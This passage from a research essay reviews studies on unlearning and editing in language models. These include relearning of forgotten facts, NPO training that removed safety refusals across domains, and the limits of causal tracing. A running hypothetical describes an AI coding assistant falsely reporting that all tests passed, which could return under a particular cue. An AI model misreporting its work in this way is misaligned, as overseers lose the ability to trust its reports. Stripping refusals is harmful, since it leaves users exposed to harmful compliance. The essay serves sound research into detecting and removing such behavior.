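Yoon and colleagues traced the recovery to the format of the answers, each of which consists of a standard opening, "The full name of the author...", followed by a name. Unlearning had reduced the probability of the opening much more than that of the name, because every answer in this format contributed to suppressing the same opening. In terms of the small model, the gate was attached to this wording. Once retraining on other authors restored the opening, the model produced the names again. When the researchers reworded the questions in many different ways before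 unlearning, the model lost the names more evenly, and after 50 steps of unlearning the same retraining no longer brought them back.

In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) used retraining texts of high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten topic, and the more relevant texts seemed to restore more of the forgotten knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that the sets differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. With equal training, the more relevant texts lost most of their advantage. Even meaningless Latin filler text restored forgotten Harry Potter answers about as well as text on the subject.

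A shared suppression should also be removable without any retraining. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tried this on models that had learned facts about fictitious authors and then learned to answer "I don't know" about a few of them. They made a second copy unlearn *other* authors and recorded how this changed its internal activity. Subtracting that change from the first model's activity restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. Random changes of the same size restored much less. The forgotten facts played no part in calculating the correction, so it must have undone something common to both acts of unlearning. (These percentages are best cases, because the researchers adjusted the strength of the correction to the forgotten facts.)

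Forgetting also spread between languages. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in Turkish could answer only 11% of the questions in English. Yet when Xiang and colleagues made it unlearn the facts in English, its score in Turkish fell from 99% to 44%. Suppression shared across languages, such as a general habit of saying "I don't know" about these authors, would produce this spread. It may also be partly true that the model stores one copy of each fact for all languages, but the spread alone can't establish that.

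*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) offers evidence on the other side, that RMU does erase knowledge. It uses a readout designed to detect knowledge that a model won't reveal. The readout remains high in models trained to hide what they know, but after RMU it fell from 0.85 to 0.39 in a Gemma model, close to the 0.35 for things the model had never known. In a Zephyr model it fell from 0.91 to 0.46. But Deeb and Roger retrained a Zephyr model that had undergone RMU and recovered most of its lost accuracy. Their result is stronger evidence than the readout, because RMU works by disrupting internal activity, and a readout of that activity may fail even when the weights still contain the facts.

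### Erased clauses in readable weights

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) checked whether unlearning removes knowledge from the weights, using networks small enough to read directly. Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula made of several clauses. A clause might require four particular inputs to be on, and the network should output "yes" if at least one clause is satisfied. After training, the clauses are visible as groups of large weights in the first layer.

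The researchers made each network stop detecting one clause while it went on detecting the others. They used three methods: gradient ascent, subtracting a *task vector* (the weight change that extra training on the clause would cause), and distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They compared the clause's weights before and after, then retrained the networks on the *other* clauses only. The table gives results for formulas whose clauses have no inputs in common:

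| Method | Distance between old and new clause weights (0 = same direction, 1 = unrelated) | Networks that detected the erased clause again |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 83% |
| Distillation | 0.99–1.01 | 0% |

The first two methods left the clause almost untouched in the weights, though the network no longer responded to it. Many networks began responding to it again after training on clauses that shared none of its inputs. So in this case, clauses returning together didn't mean that the network stored them as one item. They did share some hidden units, because one unit can serve several clauses.

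The 54% of networks that did not recover after gradient ascent had clause weights as intact as those of the networks that did, so a failed relearning test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

Kodama and colleagues tested whether retraining restores the clause's original encoding or only revives the clause by randomly disturbing the weights until a fragile suppression fails. They compared the directions in which the weights changed during retraining and during erasure. More than 90% of the movement lay along the same line, so they concluded that retraining tends to restore the original encoding. They don't yet know why training on other clauses would do this, or whether it also happens in large models.

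Suppression can also become real loss if training continues to change the underlying features. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then to stop reporting one feature. When they had let only the output layer change, resetting a single number (the feature's bias) restored much of the network's ability to detect the feature, raising its score from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the compressing layer had changed at the same rate as the output layer, the score after the same reset was still at chance (0.501).

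Samanta and colleagues also tried a repair that made the silent output respond strongly again, but mostly to inputs that lacked the feature. A relearning test therefore has to check that the model's restored answers are correct.

### Removing refusals in one domain

The studies so far concern facts, but developers also use unlearning to remove behavior. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, removed refusals from two models that had been through safety training, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected the models' own refusals of requests about cybersecurity, 620 from Mistral and 700 from Qwen, and used NPO to make them less likely. The training data contained no harmful answers to imitate. In a second experiment they did the same with refusals in a category they called "safety". Then they measured how often the models refused in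 seven domains, and how often they refused harmless requests:

| Refusals (%) | Mistral: original | Mistral: cybersecurity removed | Mistral: safety removed | Qwen: original | Qwen: cybersecurity removed | Qwen: safety removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 | 100 | 95 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
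| Sensitive content | 23 | 24 | 17 | 35 | 25 | 7 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 | 42 | 42 | 33 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 10 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Harmless requests | 42 | 45 | 35 | 52 | 47 | 11 |

Mushtaq and colleagues call the wider loss of refusals emergent misalignment. The term is rather strong, because the models became more willing to comply with bad requests, which is different from volunteering praise for dictators. The "safety" category is also broad, drawn from several general collections of harmful prompts, so it is not very surprising that removing its refusals had a wide effect. Removing the cybersecurity refusals is a better test of a narrow change, and its effects were modest except for a 30-point drop in Mistral's safety refusals.

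After the safety refusals were gone, Qwen also refused far fewer *harmless* requests. This suggests that the training weakened a general tendency to refuse, and it gives no particular support to the idea of a harmful character. (For this one experiment the researchers had to retrain all of Qwen's weights instead of a small LoRA addition, which may have widened the effect.)

Shared wording could explain some of the spread, but the subject of the request evidently matters too. Refusals on many subjects presumably begin in similar ways, and NPO would make those openings less likely everywhere, as gradient ascent did with "The full name of the author". If wording were the only cause, removing the cybersecurity refusals should also have reduced Mistral's refusals about bias, which hardly changed. Before any unlearning, Mistral's internal activity on cybersecurity prompts was more similar to its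 activity on safety prompts than to its activity in the other domains, though the safety category overlapped with all of them. The spread followed the same pattern. That would happen if related domains shared a computation for refusing, or if NPO had created a new habit of complying that extended to similar prompts.

A relearning test could help separate these explanations. If retraining a model to refuse only cybersecurity requests also restored its refusals about bias and privacy, a shared suppression would be likely. Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from all the affected domains to the training, which raised Mistral's refusals about bias from 40% to 57% and about cybersecurity from 10% to 70%. Because they added all the domains at once, their results don't show whether retraining on one domain can restore refusals in another.

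Suppose the company's engineers use NPO on their assistant's false billing reports. The sentence "All forty tests passed" is false in those sessions, but it is correct whenever every test does pass. If unlearning mainly suppresses the sentence, the assistant may also avoid it after successful runs. Later training on honest reports of successful runs, in which a reviewer would find nothing wrong, would then restore the sentence. The false reports might come back with it, just as the forgotten names came back after questions about other authors.

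The engineers could adapt Deeb and Roger's test by making the assistant unlearn false reports on five projects, retraining it on false reports from four of them and testing it on the fifth. But projects aren't independent as birthdays are, so an assistant that had never misreported anything could learn from four projects to misreport on a fifth. The engineers would therefore need to give such an assistant the same retraining as a control. If the unlearned assistant began to misreport on the fifth project much sooner than the control did, the unlearning had probably left something behind. This could be a general rule or a large set of stored sessions, since removing one shared suppression would bring back either.

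## Whether spread reveals storage, premise by premise

Most of the other tests have a gap like the one in the relearning test. The gaps are easier to find if we write out the reasoning from spread to storage:

1. If one shared rule produces a behavior, changing that rule changes the behavior everywhere.
2. If separate cases produce it, a change alters the behavior only on the inputs it targets.
3. The perturbation acts on whatever produces the behavior and adds nothing of its own.
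4. The test inputs cover the conditions under which the behavior appears.

Therefore, wide spread shows a general rule and narrow spread shows stored cases.

Wide spread excludes stored cases only if premise 2 is true, and narrow spread excludes a rule only if premise 1 is true. The argument also assumes that a network contains either stored cases or a rule, but Doshi and colleagues' network contained both at once.

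### Premise 1: changing a rule changes everything

This premise is nearly true by definition, and removing the five frequencies from the clock-arithmetic network bore it out.

But testers can rarely be sure that they have changed the rule. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied calculations in which a language model's only mistake is one wrong plus or minus sign. In five models and two kinds of problem, 70–100% of these errors formed in the last quarter of the network. The researchers subtracted from the model's internal activity the direction that separates plus from minus. In Llama-3.3-70B, this corrected 13 of 14 new errors of one type. In Phi-4, the decision was just as easy to locate, but the same change did almost nothing. About 15 layers were writing the sign redundantly, and the model's output favored the wrong sign by a much larger margin.

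A general tendency can also look like separate errors to someone who sees only the model's answers. In one of the Qwen models, certain layers push the output towards a minus sign whatever the right answer is, and a later layer counteracts this when the model is about to write a plus. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model goes wrong when nothing counteracts the push towards minus.

Even a computation with a single compact variable may reach the output by many routes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two small algebra tasks. In one, removing a single connection eliminated 94% of the studied effect, while in the other no single component accounted for more than 24%.

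Testers can address this objection by removing components in groups and by measuring scores as well as answers. The premise then holds as a claim about rules, but narrow spread still counts against a rule only if the tester has separate evidence that the perturbation changed the rule.

### Premise 2: separate cases change separately

Premise 2 can hold very well when stored cases have little in common, as it did for the random answers in Doshi and colleagues' network. But most models don't separate cases so neatly, and a change to one case can spread to another through the features they share, as it did in the linear model.

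Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much this matters. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles. They let biology articles change only a small reserved group of weights for a share of the training steps, which ranged from none in the first model to all in the last. The larger this share, the less the model's internal activity on biology overlapped with its activity on other subjects. They then made every model unlearn biology by three methods. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the model with the most overlap under two of the methods, and about three-quarters as much under the third.

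No single rule produces facts about both frogs and French kings, so something else must have caused the extra damage, and shared structure is the obvious candidate. Wybitul and colleagues concede that their training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models. The image classifiers that Liang and Li studied pose an equal problem for the premise, because unlearning damaged other pictures less after the networks had learned to generalize.

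The best reply is to measure spread against a baseline. Suppose a model has memorized a list of random phone numbers, which no rule could produce. If correcting one false report changes other false reports far more than correcting one phone number changes other phone numbers, shared features alone are less likely to explain the spread. Few of the experiments described so far include such a baseline.

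### Premise 3: the perturbation adds nothing of its own

ROME is based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. If so, the way an edit spreads would be good evidence about the stored fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already got right.

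They first located each fact by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might complete it with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the name reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copied the original activity from five neighboring layers into the noisy run and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

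If restoring the layers around layer 15 brought the probability back to 0.47, the effect there would be about 0.51. Next they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, making the edit separately at each of nine layers. If a fact's location were a good guide to editing, edits should have worked best at layers with a large tracing effect.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

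These figures are a little less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most in a task they designed to imitate tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise.

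They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing shows where a model's activity carries a fact, not where a change will work best. An edit can then succeed without changing the stored fact, and its ripple effects may come from the override. *The Anatomy of an Edit* supports this view, finding that when edits succeed, attention in the middle and later layers mainly promotes the new answer.

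Later work has mostly made the problem worse. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a method that makes a model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units within its attention layers. With the method's standard edits, the 16 chosen heads worked far better than random ones. When the researchers optimized the edits, random sets of 16 often worked just as well, and so did five of 24 single heads picked at random. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) edited models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them out.

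The main defence of localization is that causal tracing picks out the wrong components. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, from the later components that turn it into an answer. Editing only the lookup layers made the new answer carry over much better to multiple-choice questions. Retraining on half of the edited athletes then recovered only about 20% of the forgotten information, compared with up to 63% after edits to components chosen by causal tracing. Similarly, *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) reports better unlearning from fine-tuning only the weights most critical to the examples to be forgotten.

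Two experiments avoided the problem of finding the right weights by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go, and they reached different conclusions. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught models facts about fictitious authors by training only a random 10% of the vectors thought to store facts. They then made the models unlearn the facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. The results of these two approaches did not differ significantly for any of the four unlearning methods tested.

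In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) placed the personal details of invented people in chosen weights. They scored unlearning methods by how well the changes picked out those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most precise existing method scored 0.515, but judging by the model's answers, it seemed to remove the email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the weights to change. The second method scored 0.915, and fewer email addresses came back than with the first after further training on other people's details. For phone and license numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to this retraining.

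The results may conflict because the two groups measured different things. Lee and colleagues compared forgetting and retention, while the informed method of Boglioni and colleagues showed its clearest advantage in resistance to retraining. That method also used a different training objective from the alternatives, so location may not explain the whole advantage. A model's answers can change in the same way whether or not the perturbation reached the stored knowledge, so Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, recommend inspecting the weights as well as the behavior.

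Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues inserted spread much further when the model learned them from documents than from edits. Testers can partly compensate for this weakness by using several kinds of perturbation, since a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be produced by one kind alone.

### Premise 4: the tests cover the right conditions

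A tester can defend premise 4 by trying many varied prompts, but all of them may still lack a rare cue, as with the model that gave harmful answers mainly when a prompt looked like code. The resulting mistake depends on the type of test. If the engineers train an honest assistant to misreport on billing and then test it elsewhere without the necessary cue, they will miss some of the spread and may wrongly infer stored cases. If they correct a dishonest assistant but test it without the cue that still triggers false reports, the correction will seem to have spread everywhere, and they may wrongly infer a rule.

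The engineers can avoid this by claiming only that the correction holds under the 64 combinations of cues they tested.

### How far one result should move the odds

Since every premise has exceptions, spread can't prove how a model stores a behavior, but it can still make one explanation more likely. Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. The engineers begin by giving a general rule and stored cases a probability of 0.5 each. They assume that a correction spreads widely for 80% of behaviors that come from rules and 30% of behaviors that come from stored cases. If the billing correction spreads widely, the probability of a rule becomes

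$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73.$$

If it had spread narrowly, the probability would have fallen to 0.22.

If a second test has the same rates and also shows wide spread, the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88, provided the two tests are independent. They are independent if, once we know how the model stores the behavior, the first result doesn't help predict the second. They would not be independent if the correction spread because test logs from every project share the same wording. A second test on similar logs would then show wide spread however the assistant stored the behavior, and the probability would stay at 0.73. In a less extreme case, the second test might show wide spread for 90% of the rules and 80% of the case stores that showed it in the first test. The probability would then rise only to 0.75.

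Training false reports into one copy of the assistant and training them out of another are not independent tests, because both changes follow the same gradients. Deleting weight components is a better second test because it fails for different reasons.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that stored cases spread widely 30% of the time. If they spread widely 60% of the time, the first test raises the probability only to 0.57. Nobody has measured these rates for anything like false test reports, and measuring them would require models whose method of storage is already known.

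### A stronger test for the false reports

The engineers could build such models themselves. For a stored-case control, they would train an honest assistant on failing logs from many projects, with a false closing message for a random 5% of the logs. No rule predicts which logs those are, so a copy that reproduces the false messages for the same logs must have stored them. For a rule control, they would train another copy to misreport every failing log, then check that it also misreports logs from kinds of projects absent from its training. The rule control is less certain, because the copy might handle new logs by comparing them with stored ones.

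They would then correct the billing reports in both controls and in the real assistant, and look at logs from other projects where each model had misreported before. Ten copies of each control would give rough estimates to replace the invented 80% and 30%. Those estimates might still not apply to the real assistant, because a habit from a short fine-tune may spread differently from one the assistant acquired during its original training.

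The engineers should both add and remove the behavior. They would add false billing reports to an honest copy and test it on the game and the weather site. They would also try to remove the behavior from two copies of the misreporting assistant, by correcting the billing reports in one and deleting groups of weight components in the other. In each case they would record both the message and the score for "passed".

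Each change needs a matching change that should have no effect. The engineers could, for example, correct the date format in the same billing sessions or delete the same number of random components. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) accepts a claim about where a behavior is located only after a comparison with random sets of components of the same size. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, use random changes to set separate thresholds for the intended effect, damage to related knowledge and damage to general abilities. In their main experiment, the best directions they found produced the intended effect without damage in 12.3% of cases, not much more than the 8.9% for random directions.

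Jing and colleagues also found that a model's response to a weak change predicted its response to stronger ones much better than measures of location did. The engineers could therefore start with a few training steps or a small edit and drop any change that mostly causes damage.

The engineers should run every copy through the sweep of 64 cue combinations before and after the change. They would add ordinary coding tasks and sessions in which all the tests pass, to check for general damage. Agarwal and colleagues looked for such damage by applying their change to correct answers too. In Llama it spoiled none of 72 correct plus signs, but in Mistral-Small it damaged correct answers of both kinds. They also wrote down their predictions before looking at the new data, and 23 of 29 checks passed. The engineers should also write theirs down first, because with so many comparisons some will look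 meaningful by chance.

If they have the resources, they should also retrain a smaller version of the assistant several times without any of the sessions that contain false reports. This would show whether those sessions caused the habit, though not how the original assistant stored it. They could also compare the corrected assistant with the retrained ones, much as Lee and colleagues used a model trained without the facts to be forgotten as their standard.

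The results might look like one of these:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The billing correction spreads much further than in the stored-case controls, and deleting one group of components ends the false reports everywhere without other damage | A general rule |
| The billing correction affects only billing, as in the stored-case controls, and each group of components affects only a few logs | Stored cases |
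| Correcting the date format reduces false reports as much as correcting the reports themselves | General damage, or a change in how the assistant writes closing messages |
| False reports stop in ordinary sessions but return with a particular cue | A mask over the behavior, which could come from either kind of storage |

A mixed result is quite possible. If the billing correction spreads widely but no deletion has a wide effect, the assistant may have a rule with many redundant components, or it may have stored sessions that share many features. The engineers could then delete larger groups of components, or train on billing logs reworded to share as little as possible with the other projects' logs. If the correction still spread to the game and the weather site, shared wording would be a much less likely explanation.
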